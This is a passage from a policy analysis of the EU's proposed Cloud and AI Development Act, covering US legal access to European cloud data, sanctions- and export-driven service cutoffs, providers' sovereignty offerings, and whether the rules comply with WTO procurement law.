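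Market concentration makes the risk more serious. Every country relies on foreign suppliers, and a buyer who loses one can often switch to another. That is harder when the three hyperscalers that dominate the European market are all under US jurisdiction, because one US government decision could affect hospitals, courts and ministries across the EU at once. There is a good argument for a common rule here, since a town choosing an email service has little reason to consider this risk when its own choice barely changes Europe's overall dependence.

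Existing EU laws deal with only part of the problem. For example, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers transfers of personal data but does not ensure that a service keeps running. The Commission wants services that support emergency management, civil protection and disaster response to have an appropriate assurance level. An outage during a flood could kill people, so preventing even an unlikely one may be worthwhile.

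The Parliament's research service reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while those who consider it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. French senators made much the same case a year before CADA in *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the Sénat's summary of a 2025 inquiry into public procurement. They called the state's decision to host a national health data platform with Microsoft a clear error, if not a political failing, and wanted the platform moved to a host immune to extraterritorial laws. They also called for a European preference in every sector of public purchasing, modelled on the Buy American Act, which would go well beyond CADA.

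### Foreign access to data

On 10 June 2025, the same inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, under oath. The senators asked about data from customers of UGAP, a central purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls. They wanted to know whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass this data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He could not, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*, but he added that this had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft's representatives also acknowledged that the company provides data when legally compelled to.

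A committee of the French National Assembly put similar questions to all three hyperscalers on 13 May 2026, again under oath. The record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), shows that two of them were reluctant to answer. Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the inquiry's work, asked whether they would have to hand over French data if a US judge approved a request and all appeals failed. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, replied that legal and technical obstacles made this almost impossible, and offered a written answer. Amazon's representative called the situation hypothetical. Google's representative said more directly that the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates.

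Chatelain took the lack of a clear "no" from the others as a "yes". That seems right, since an American company could not refuse a final US court order without breaking US law. The companies' evidence on how often they disclose data is more reassuring, although it has gaps:

| Company | What its representatives told the committee | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No request has led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States | Disclosures of private individuals' data |
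| Microsoft | It has never disclosed data from European public administrations, and there was one case involving a private company in three years | Which country the company was in and what the US authorities wanted |
| Google | US law allows it to publish only broad ranges for intelligence requests, such as 0 to 500 | The exact number and how many requests concerned European customers |

Google also receives about 15,000 requests for information and orders a year from French courts and administrative authorities, and answers 80% of them. These requests come from French bodies, so the figures do not measure American access to data.

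Philippe Latombe, who chaired the committee, doubted that the companies could publish exact totals when some American requests are secret. He remarked that if the totals were right, the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act would serve no purpose. That goes too far, because both laws also reach individuals' accounts and data held in the United States. His concern about secrecy is stronger, because Google's representative admitted that its French staff knew only the published ranges. A local executive could therefore testify honestly and still be unaware of a disclosure.

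On this evidence, American authorities rarely obtain a European public body's data through its cloud provider, at least in criminal cases. Much less is known about intelligence requests. The case for protection therefore depends mainly on how much harm a single disclosure could do. The potential harm could justify strict rules for a list of police informants, but not for a library catalogue.

### Two interruptions of service

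#### The International Criminal Court

In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, because of US sanctions on court officials. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

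Both accounts could be partly true, since the court could have kept its email while its prosecutor, Khan, lost his. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports Smith as saying that Microsoft remained in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account, in order to keep its services running. Who decided to disconnect him remains disputed. De Bilbao repeated in 2026 that Microsoft had not cut off the court, but gave no further details.

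The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who is also under US sanctions, is less famous but better evidence. When Latombe asked at the Assemblée nationale hearing, Google's representative confirmed that Guillou could not open a Gmail account or use Google's office software, even as a private individual. A US decision had therefore stopped a European judge at a court in the Netherlands from using an ordinary online service.

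Both cases involved individuals the US had sanctioned, not a government losing its whole cloud. Google says it helps users retrieve their data where the law permits. But a public body can struggle to function if the person in charge loses email, and other officials might hesitate to make a decision that could put them on a sanctions list.

#### The withdrawal of two AI models

The US export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, affected far more people. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone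 because it could not check its users' nationality on a large scale.

Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that European users lost access to Anthropic's latest AI models. They had almost no warning. Anthropic received the U.S. government's letter on a Friday afternoon and withdrew the models the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government did not specify its national security concerns in the letter, and Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding. The company restored access 19 days later. The Commerce Department lifted the controls without explaining them, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

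The Commission connected the episode to its own plans within two days. A spokesperson said that it was examining the practical consequences for European users and that such restrictions should not discriminate against partners, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen then urged the EU to quickly adopt its measures against foreign dependence.

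The practical damage was probably small. Anthropic had made Fable 5 widely available only that week and had kept Mythos 5 under tight restrictions, so few public services can have depended on either. American users lost access too. The order covered AI models but not the storage, email and computing services that make up most of a public body's cloud.

The case is much stronger evidence of what the US government is willing to do. The order targeted foreigners as a group, including citizens of allied countries, and took effect within hours. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department stretched export controls, which normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, to cover the mere use of a model. The US government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic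 “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Even a European buyer who had studied American law carefully in May 2026 could hardly have predicted the order.

This weakens one of the companies' main arguments. De Bilbao told the French committee that a "kill switch", meaning a deliberate shutdown of services in Europe, was extremely unlikely because it would be suicidal for Microsoft's business. She also pointed out that Microsoft is not the US government. Her commercial argument is convincing as long as Microsoft makes the decision, but Anthropic had to withdraw its new models even though it had every commercial reason to keep them running.

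CADA might not have prevented the interruption. A public body using the models through a level 1 service would have lost them like everyone else, because level 1 has no criterion on foreign orders to stop a service. An EU-controlled provider with a licensed copy could have kept running it, but an order against use by foreigners could have covered that copy too, leaving the provider to decide whether to obey.

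### Economic and political pressure

The evidence that governments use cloud dependence as leverage is weaker. The Parliament's research service notes that the US has increased pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. Latombe also cited a diplomatic cable in which, he said, US secretary of state Marco Rubio called for opposition to European regulation. The companies answered that they lobby openly and for their own interests. None of this involved a threat to cut off cloud services, though such a threat could work even if nobody made it publicly.

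Economic dependence is easier to document. The French health data platform was supposed to use Microsoft for two years. According to the Sénat, it was still using Microsoft six years after its creation because the state never carried out its plan to move the data elsewhere. Documents given to the inquiry suggested that a French host had also met the security requirements initially, but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The senators expected moving the platform now to cost far more than choosing a sovereign host at the start would have.

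Prices are another concern. The IT director of a large organisation told the French committee that a new Microsoft contract cost 20% more for the same services, and that Microsoft had asked customers not to reveal such increases. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft publishes its prices. She said exchange rates were the reason for both its last general increase, of 11% in 2023, and a decrease of about 7.6% in February 2026. One contract is not enough to establish monopoly pricing, but an increase of this size shows why buyers want a credible alternative.

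This part of the Commission's case gives the least support to the assurance levels, which do not address prices or switching. Other measures may already be helping. Amazon and Google both told the committee that customers who leave no longer pay to take their data with them, a change the EU's Data Act encouraged. Google's representative said restrictive software licences were the bigger obstacle. Google competes with Microsoft and had complained to the Commission about Microsoft's licensing, so he had an interest in this argument, but Amazon's representative and France's competition authority have raised similar concerns.

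### What the providers offer in reply

The Commission's criticism of existing "sovereign" products in recital 48 is too sweeping, because the products differ a great deal. Some block one threat quite effectively but do nothing about another.

| Safeguard | Foreign order for data | Foreign order to stop the service | Loss of software updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys held only by the customer | Protects stored files, less so data that the service must read | No protection | No protection |
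| Separate European operation owned by a US company | Makes access harder, but the parent is still under US law | Could keep running for a time | Local staff can maintain a copy of the code |
| Contractual promises and court challenges | Can delay or defeat an order | Too slow if the order takes effect at once | Little protection |
| Disconnected software on the customer's own machines | Strong protection | Strong protection for what is already installed | No protection |
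| EU-controlled operator using US software | Strong protection | Strong protection for the running service | Limited protection |

#### Customer-held keys

Encryption with a key that only the customer holds is the best protection against the CLOUD Act, at least for stored files. Microsoft told the committee that it encrypts all data in storage and in transit, and that customers can keep their own keys. A customer who loses the key loses access to the data. Amazon also encrypts customers' data by default, but it manages the keys itself unless the customer arranges otherwise.

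For services that must read the data while they work, Microsoft offers "confidential computing", in which the data stay encrypted except inside the processor. Amazon relies on Nitro, a hardware security system that it says prevents its own staff from seeing customers' data. With both, customers must trust systems that the American company designed and updates. Neither Microsoft's technology director in France nor Amazon's representative knew what share of customers hold their own keys, so the protection customers have in practice may be much weaker than what the companies offer.

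Encryption does not keep a service running. If a provider closes a ministry's account, the ministry's encryption key is useless unless the ministry has a copy of the data elsewhere.

#### European staff and separate operations

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centres in Germany. The company says that the service is physically separate from the rest of its cloud and that only European staff operate it. It says these staff have all the source code and could keep the service running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. Amazon's representative also cited a Dutch justice ministry study, published in February, which judged the events that could interrupt the service to be improbable.

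This arrangement addresses several of the Commission's worries about remote access and sabotage. Staff in the United States could not tamper with the system during routine support, and a technical failure there would not spread to Europe. But Amazon still owns the business. If the US government ordered the parent company to close an account, the European managers would have to choose between their owner's instructions and European law. Amazon says it has set up the company so that German and EU law come first, but nobody has tested this in a real conflict.

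Microsoft's EU Data Boundary keeps customers' data in the EU and neighbouring countries such as Norway, but it offers less protection because location alone does not stop a CLOUD Act order.

#### Promises and court challenges

Microsoft's contracts commit it to challenging requests for customers' data in court, and the company says it has already won a case against a US intelligence order. Its president, Brad Smith, has also promised to contest any order to halt its European data centres. If Microsoft were losing such a case, it would let European partners keep the service running with code stored in Switzerland, according to Fortune. Google has promised customers access to its code if it has to interrupt its services, though its representative admitted that customers would need their own engineers and that running the code would not be simple.

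These promises have some value. A company that resists every request discourages weak ones, and a public body can claim damages if the company breaks its contract. But a contract cannot override a law, and a legal challenge takes time. Amazon promises users of its European Sovereign Cloud 12 months' notice before it ends a service, which is also the longest period CADA would allow for moving to another provider. A government order may not allow that much time, as the one to Anthropic took effect on the day it arrived.

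#### Disconnected systems and European operators

Customers get the most complete protection by cutting the connection to the American company. Google and Microsoft both sell software that customers can run on their own machines with no link to the supplier, which Google says is popular in defence and finance. The customer keeps control of its data and the supplier cannot switch the system off remotely, but the customer has to run the machines itself and loses much of the convenience of the cloud.

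A European operator can do this work for many customers at once. Thales controls S3NS, its joint venture with Google. Google owns 5% and has an observer's seat without a vote or veto. It delivers each update to a secure server, and Thales decides whether to install it. Orange and Capgemini have set up a similar company, Bleu, which offers Microsoft's services, including Office. Microsoft owns no part of Bleu.

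S3NS is also some of the best evidence that purchasing rules can change how American companies behave. Google's representative told the committee that France's 2021 policy on sensitive data had convinced Google that, as an American company, it could no longer sell in that market on its own. Google instead transferred its technology to a competitor. France's security agency certified S3NS in December 2025, after five years of work. CADA's level 3 could encourage similar arrangements in other countries, but if those took as long, many would not be ready when the rules began to apply.

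Recital 48 is therefore right about the threat of disruption to products in which an American company keeps control of the service. It is less accurate about access to data, where strong encryption can help a great deal. The Commission seems to accept this, since level 2 would admit foreign-controlled providers that prove their safeguards work.

### European owners can be exposed too

An EU-owned provider has no foreign parent company, but it is still subject to the CLOUD Act if it has a sufficient presence in the United States. If it has American customers or uses American banks, it might also follow US sanctions to protect its business there, even if no owner orders it to. CADA's safeguard against foreign sanctions covers obligations that arise from foreign control, so it might not help a judge whom an EU-owned provider cut off for commercial reasons.

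American components create another dependence. If the US stopped Google from supplying S3NS, the service would keep running at first, but security flaws would put it at risk. Thales has promised to maintain it for 12 months if there is a problem with updates. Chatelain told the committee that France's security agency estimates that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit a flaw when a system misses an update, while other professionals had told her 24 hours. Microsoft's technology director expected the risk to take half a year or more to become serious, because other defences can block an attack before it reaches the flaw. If the agency's estimate is closer, Thales would need engineers who could repair Google's software within days. This is possible because Thales has access to the code, but it would not be easy.

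European governments can demand data as well. De Bilbao pointed to the EU's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence, which lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce data wherever they are stored. A customer that moved to a European provider would therefore still face compulsory access, but the authorities making the demands would be subject to EU law and the customer could challenge the demands in European courts. This is a real improvement for a European public body, especially where it might otherwise never learn that a foreign intelligence service had asked for its files.

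Some threats to data, such as military attack, don't depend on who owns the cloud provider. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon helped the Ukrainian government move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 public authorities out of data centres that Russia might destroy, and Microsoft helped transfer data and critical services to other parts of Europe. The data became safer because an American company held them abroad. Under CADA, an EU government that feared an attack could still spread its data across several member states, but it would need a provider with enough capacity and skill to do so quickly.

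## The case that the rules discriminate, and the trade-law test

Many technology companies from outside the EU object that CADA would rule out a cloud provider because of who controls it, however secure its service is. Their main representative in Brussels is CCIA Europe, part of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. On the day of the proposal, the association said it wanted the Parliament and the Council to abandon the text (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

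Five days later, associations from Australia, Canada and Japan joined CCIA in a letter to telecoms ministers, *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026). They asked for changes that respect "non-discrimination, proportionality, and openness to key trade partners". The signatories also claim to speak for British companies, though no British association signed the letter, and none of the four signatories represents European public buyers. The title of CCIA's October position paper, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), suggests that CCIA may have become more conciliatory since then.

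European governments support these groups less than they once did. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark used to resist French plans for sovereignty rules, but Propp reports that most of the northern sceptics had changed their minds by 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fiche* (2026), an assessment for the Dutch parliament, supports CADA in broad outline.

### Whether ownership is a good measure of security

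CCIA wants "verifiable technical security criteria" to replace rules based on origin. Two services could have the same encryption, staff and data centres, yet reach different levels because one has an American parent company. The law firm William Fry agrees that what a provider can achieve under CADA depends more on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction than on its engineering. The US Chamber of Commerce makes a related point. *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble* (Heiber, Torres and Bradley, 2026) argues that the Commission confuses the location of a supplier's headquarters with its ability to give customers control over their systems.

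The Commission replies that the danger is partly legal. Better engineering does not change which government can give orders to a provider's owner. This is a good answer to CCIA, because a purely technical test would miss an order to stop a service, such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

It is a weaker defence of ownership as the dividing line. Propp notes that Canadian prosecutors ordered the French provider OVH to supply data in a criminal case, and that OVH acknowledges complying with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, also finds the legal position more complicated than a divide between EU and non-EU companies. Testing every provider's exposure to foreign law would match the risk more closely, but auditors would find this harder than checking who controls the company.

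### Whether 27 risk assessments would split the market

CCIA Europe predicts discrimination "in 27 different ways", because each EU government would decide which level each activity needs. It accuses the Commission of telling governments to discriminate while avoiding responsibility for the results.

The European Commission partly concedes the risk in recital 63 of the proposal, where it warns that different national approaches could undermine consistent application and promises central guidance on which kinds of information need which level.

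For a provider that sells in France, CADA would probably be an improvement, since one EU definition of each level would replace a national one. In a country that has no sovereignty rules today, it would create a new barrier, so CCIA's complaint has more force there. Full uniformity might not help CCIA's members, because a single EU list of activities that need level 3 would close those contracts to American-controlled providers in all 27 countries.

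### Whether public bodies would lose choice and quality

Heiber and colleagues expect higher prices for governments and slower innovation. They call these effects "not hypothetical" but give no figures. A study commissioned by CCIA Europe puts the cost at €115 billion over a decade, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026).

The Commission answers that most public services would not need the higher levels. It also expects cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing to offset what public authorities spend on compliance.

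Propp thinks the exemptions in Article 30 could still allow buyers to choose the large American providers. In 2023, France's data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft could run the national health data platform, although France has since decided to move it to a French provider. Buyers would therefore keep some choice, but only if they were willing to justify using an exemption.

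### The argument from reciprocity

The US Chamber also argues that Europe should trust American companies as the United States trusts European ones. *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026) lists examples from American defence and security contracts. Leonardo DRS, whose parent company is Italian, is the only developer of certain key components for the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines. Airbus is providing the basic architecture for 42 military communications satellites. Thales, the French company that controls the S3NS cloud, supplies electronic passport covers and biometric systems for border control.

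The US also takes ownership into account. A foreign-owned company that wants classified American contracts generally has to accept safeguards against its owner's influence, such as directors who are US citizens with security clearance, but it can then compete for them. Under CADA, an American-controlled cloud provider could not reach level 3, whatever safeguards it accepted, unless the Commission had first recognised the United States.

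The Commission presents that recognition procedure, in Article 18, as proof that CADA is open to partner countries. CCIA Europe says the procedure sets an "impossible standard" that no major technology-producing nation meets, including the EU. The claim about the EU has some basis because, as Propp notes, Belgium, France, Ireland and other member states can compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. EU sanctions have also led an American cloud provider to suspend service to a customer outside the EU.

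Article 18 accepts sanctions that are legitimate under EU law, so EU sanctions could never count against a country. If the US wrote the same test with "US law" in place of "EU law", the EU would probably fail it.

### What the procurement agreement requires

The legal argument that the rules discriminate rests mainly on the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA). Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Australia. China and India are not members, so a Chinese cloud provider could not claim rights under the agreement through its home country.

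Article IV of the GPA has four rules that matter for CADA. For contracts that the agreement covers, a member must not:

- treat suppliers, goods or services from another member less favourably than its own;
- treat a locally established supplier worse than another because of its degree of foreign affiliation or ownership;
- discriminate against a local supplier because it offers goods or services from another member;
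- seek or take account of "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content.

An Irish subsidiary of an American company is a locally established supplier, so the second rule would apply to it directly.

Each member lists the buyers and services it covers. The EU's list applies to contracts above about €140,000 for central governments and €216,000 for regional and local ones. It includes "computer and related services", a category that predates the modern cloud. CCIA's *EUCS and Trade Rules* (2023), written during the dispute over the EU's cloud certification scheme, concludes that the EU has "broad commitments covering Cloud Computing". This is probably right, since the WTO's Appellate Body, in a 2009 case about China, read an old commitment on distributing sound recordings to include online distribution.

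The United States might benefit less from the GPA than CCIA suggests. The EU covers a service for another member's suppliers only to the extent that that member covers it too. The US list excludes "teleprocessing and timesharing" services, and US federal purchasing codes later put cloud computing in the same category. The EU could therefore argue that American cloud providers have no rights under the GPA. A country without such an exclusion would be better placed to complain.

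CCIA also cites the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), but the agreement's main rules on equal treatment do not apply to services that governments buy for their own use. The GATS would matter more if the Commission used Article 31 to impose similar requirements on banks or energy companies.

### The tests for a public-order exception

In recital 64, the Commission relies on Article III:2(a) of the GPA, which permits measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety". A member cannot apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade.

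No WTO panel has ruled on this exception in the GPA. Rulings on similar wording in other WTO agreements suggest how a panel would approach it:

- **A threat to public order.** The GATS requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The GPA lacks this definition, but a panel would probably borrow from it.
- **Necessity.** In a 2000 case on South Korean beef sales, the Appellate Body placed "necessary" much closer to "indispensable" than to merely helpful. Panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. They also consider whether a less restrictive alternative would give the same protection.
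- **Consistent application.** The United States lost part of a 2005 case on online gambling because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. Brazil lost a 2007 case on used tyres partly because it exempted neighbouring countries for reasons unrelated to health, the aim of its ban.

The closest precedent is *EU–Energy Package*, a 2018 WTO panel report on an EU rule that required foreign-controlled companies to pass an energy-security assessment before operating gas networks. Russia had complained about the rule, and the panel found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania discriminated by applying it. The panel also rejected the EU's public-order defence.

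The ruling went only partly against this kind of screening. The scholarly review *WTO Panel Report in EU–Energy Package* finds that the panel deferred significantly to European authorities on how they administered certification. Both sides appealed in September 2018, but the Appellate Body stopped functioning before it could decide the case.

The same exception would have to support quite different parts of CADA:

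| Rule in CADA | Main conflict with the GPA | Justification in the recitals |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 for ordinary public work | Less favourable treatment of services from abroad | A common baseline against foreign access and disruption |
| EU control at levels 3 and 4 | Worse treatment because of foreign ownership | Public order |
| Points for European content | Preference for domestic goods, and offsets | A stronger European supply chain |

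### The level 1 duty

Level 1 would do little harm to the large American providers, which already have subsidiaries and data centres in the EU. But it could exclude a smaller Canadian or Australian company that serves EU customers from its home country.

The wording of Article 30 would make it hard for the EU to defend the level 1 duty as a public-order measure. The duty applies to bodies whose activities member states have *not* identified as contributing to public order. A complainant could quote that wording and argue that the EU itself has placed those activities outside the public-order exception.

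The EU could answer that weak security in many ordinary offices can together create a public danger, which is roughly the Commission's argument for a baseline. But the duty looks less necessary because level 1 does not stop a provider from obeying a foreign order for data, and the buyer can waive the location rules. The duty would also be hard to justify on data protection grounds, since the GPA's list of exceptions, unlike the one in the GATS, does not mention privacy.

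The criterion on software flaws has a clearer security purpose, but it could cause a larger dispute. Propp thinks it may conflict with US reporting laws, including the law on cyber incidents. If auditors and authorities agreed with Propp, American-controlled providers could lose access even to level 1.

### The ownership rule at levels 3 and 4

The ban on foreign control conflicts with the GPA most directly, because Article IV forbids treating suppliers worse because they are foreign-owned. The EU would need to rely on the exception. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court and the order to Anthropic are evidence of a real threat. A panel would probably accept that keeping hospitals and police systems running is a fundamental interest of society.

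The seriousness of the threat is debatable. The Dutch justice ministry's study of Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud found that US access to data, or a suspension of services because of sanctions, was unlikely but "certainly not inconceivable", according to a government answer to the Dutch House of Representatives (2026).

The EU would find necessity harder to prove. A complainant would offer level 2 as the less restrictive alternative, since a foreign-controlled provider at that level must already be unable to hand over data or stop the service. The EU would have to explain what the ban on foreign control adds once an auditor has confirmed that the provider can do neither. The complainant could also point to the European Defence Fund, which funds military research and accepts foreign-controlled companies subject to guarantees.

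The EU's best answer is that WTO members can choose how much risk to accept. Level 2 safeguards may depend on European managers defying their owner in a crisis, and a government could reasonably refuse to rely on that for its most critical systems. This answer becomes less convincing as a state places more systems at level 3, such as most of its hospital and tax services.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) criticises the Commission for treating dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk. That narrow approach would be easier to defend at the WTO than a general plan to shift the market, because it targets specific security risks.

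#### Whether the rule is consistent

The EU could argue that excluding American companies is not arbitrary, because other countries may not have laws comparable to the CLOUD Act or US sanctions law.

Article 18 weakens this argument. Two of its conditions concern European companies' access to the other country's market and public contracts. Suppose Japanese law posed no threat to European data or services, but the Commission refused recognition because Japan gave European cloud providers too little access to public contracts. The refusal might help the EU in trade negotiations, but it would not make European data or services safer. This resembles the problem in the Brazilian tyre case. Removing the two conditions would strengthen the EU's legal defence but reduce its bargaining power somewhat.

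The treatment of European companies with business abroad is another weak point in the EU's case. Level 2 requires them to separate their foreign subsidiaries, which helps. But if a French provider could reach level 3 with that separation while a Canadian-controlled one with equally effective safeguards could not, a panel would ask the EU to explain the difference.

A complainant could also use the EU's industrial ambitions as evidence of a disguised restriction. The Commission wants public buyers to use their purchases to reduce dependence and create opportunities for smaller EU-based providers. According to Propp, OVHcloud estimates that to reach a competitive scale it needs 15% of Europe's public-sector purchasing to be closed to foreign competition. The Commission estimates that levels 3 and 4 would cover about 10% of uses. An industrial benefit would encourage a panel to examine the security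 reasons closely, though it does not by itself make a security measure unlawful.

Level 4 has no exception for any country, even one with no power to demand data or interrupt services. For defence contracts, however, the EU could use a more lenient GPA provision, Article III:1, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in purchases that are indispensable for national security or defence. Recital 64 does not mention this provision. Article III:1 would fit a contract for a military planning system much better than one for a hospital's patient records.

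### Points for European content

The points for "Union added value" would be the hardest part to defend. Rewarding European hardware and software closely matches the GPA's definition of an offset, and the GPA forbids buyers from even taking offsets into account. Capping the points at a low number would not solve the problem, because the ban has no minimum threshold.

The public-order argument barely applies to these points. Recital 67 contains no public-order reason for them, and Article 32 applies to innovative cloud and AI tenders whatever the risk. A tourist office buying a new chatbot would have to consider European content just as a police force would. The EU could argue that a stronger European supply chain protects it from economic pressure. But a server made in Japan would normally earn fewer points than one made in Germany, even though it poses no obvious threat to public order.

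A recent ruling against the United States suggests that a bonus can break equal-treatment rules even when foreign products remain eligible. US climate law gave clean-electricity projects an extra 10% tax credit for meeting domestic-content requirements, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *World Trade Organization strikes down climate industrial strategy again*. On 30 January 2026, a WTO panel ruled for China. Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, reports that the panel found breaches of the rules on equal treatment, investment and subsidies, and rejected the US public-morals defence. The case concerned tax credits under other WTO agreements, so it would not decide a dispute over public contracts.

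The Parliament and the Council could avoid much of the conflict by treating content from other GPA members the same as European content in covered contracts. The points would then mainly disadvantage products from countries outside the agreement, such as China. They would also help European chipmakers much less, which is presumably why the Commission did not propose this.

### The American response so far

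The US government has responded quietly to CADA itself. Propp reported in late June 2026 that American cloud providers had complained privately to the Commerce Department, which had begun to raise the matter with European officials. He thought the four levels, the exemptions and the procedure for recognising countries might be enough to prevent a trade dispute. By early December, there was no public sign of a US tariff or WTO complaint aimed at CADA.

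The EU nevertheless has reason to expect pressure from US trade policy. According to Geist (2026), the US Trade Representative's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers used the term "sovereign cloud" for the first time and listed Canada's sovereign cloud plans alongside China's ban on foreign cloud providers. Geist regards the Canadian plans as a direct response to the CLOUD Act and criticises the report for not separating legitimate security concerns from protectionism.

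The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has also announced that discrimination against American technology companies will be a target under Section 301, Appleton reports in *The Rules Washington Is Writing*. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair.

Two US threats on other subjects show how far Washington might go. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In October, the US ambassador to the EU warned of consequences if the EU limited SpaceX's access to radio frequencies, according to 15min's *FT*, which cites the Financial Times.

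A WTO case would be slower and could bring only narrower penalties. The US would normally have to wait until the EU adopted CADA, and either side could block a final result by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has lacked enough members to hear appeals since 2019. Japan, Canada and Australia could get further because they and the EU have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration instead.

A country that won a case under the GPA could retaliate only by withdrawing GPA rights, which means restricting European companies' access to its own public contracts. The European companies on Heiber's list show how much business such restrictions could put at risk, although defence contracts often fall outside the agreement. Section 301 tariffs could hit unrelated exports such as cars or wine, and the US could threaten them while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. Before the proposal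 appeared, the Dutch government told the Dutch House of Representatives that the EU must not change its rules under pressure from other countries.

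## The case that the rules would change too little

Some critics expect CADA to leave most of American companies' European business intact, although those companies object that it would shut them out. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a think tank that promotes open digital infrastructure, and Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam make this case in the most detail. In a November 2026 report on Title IV, which contains the assurance levels and the purchasing rules, they conclude that CADA is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up an open-source, interoperable European alternative.

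Writing in Lawfare, Propp describes the proposal as "squarely aimed" at the American companies' position in the European market, and quotes a senior Commission official who called its launch "Tech Liberation Day". He is describing the proposal's target, while Warso and Irion ask how much of that market would change hands.

### Dependence treated as a security risk

Warso and Irion argue that the Commission describes reliance on foreign providers as a sovereignty problem but addresses it with information security methods. A government would assess the risks to each activity's data or service separately and choose safeguards. This can make each service safer without reducing the number of public bodies that depend on the same few companies. If every hospital in a country moved to a well-protected level 2 service from Microsoft, each could satisfy its risk assessment, but all of them would still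 depend on Microsoft.

Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) defines digital sovereignty broadly, as the ability of states, organisations and individuals to "independently shape and control their digital environments". On that definition, public bodies need credible alternatives to move to, not just safeguards.

The objection applies more to the assurance levels than to the rest of Title IV. The points for European content, the objective for small companies and the joint purchasing scheme are all industrial policy. The European Commission's impact assessment also lists dependence on "a single or limited number" of foreign providers among the risks for governments to assess.

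The measures against concentration are weak. In Recital 65 of its proposal, the European Commission only asks public bodies to consider whether using several providers may be appropriate. The points for European content may not apply to ordinary purchases, since the impact assessment describes them as meant for services that are not "off the shelf, standardised or commercially available".

### The public-order threshold

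An activity can need level 2 or higher only if it contributes to public order. Warso and Irion point out that this effectively excludes about 70% of public-sector activities from assessment under the risk criteria in Article 29. For example, a school's records of its pupils' disabilities are very sensitive, but schools are generally not in a NIS2 sector, and a leak would harm families more than public order. The government could not require level 2 just because the records are sensitive.

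How much the threshold excludes depends on what "public order" means. In recital 64, the European Commission names critical dependencies, unauthorised access to data and espionage as risks the EU must address to preserve public order. A government could cite this passage to classify a wide range of work as public-order work, but such a broad reading would weaken the EU's defence under trade law.

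#### A minimum or a ceiling

Warso and Irion also see a risk that the framework would limit how much sovereignty a public body can demand. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) presents a separate position paper by Irion and four colleagues and quotes her warning that CADA "could even prevent public sector organisations from consciously choosing a European alternative". She fears it could undermine Dutch efforts to depend less on large technology companies.

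The European Commission calls level 1 a "minimum requirement", and a European provider could always win a level 1 tender on price or quality. It is less clear whether a city could insist on level 3 for its schools. The Commission justifies restricting competition at the higher levels on grounds of public order, so a city that could not cite public order could face a legal challenge from an excluded bidder. The Commission also says it chose a regulation to "fully harmonise" the rules on cloud services, and full harmonisation usually stops member states from adding stricter rules.

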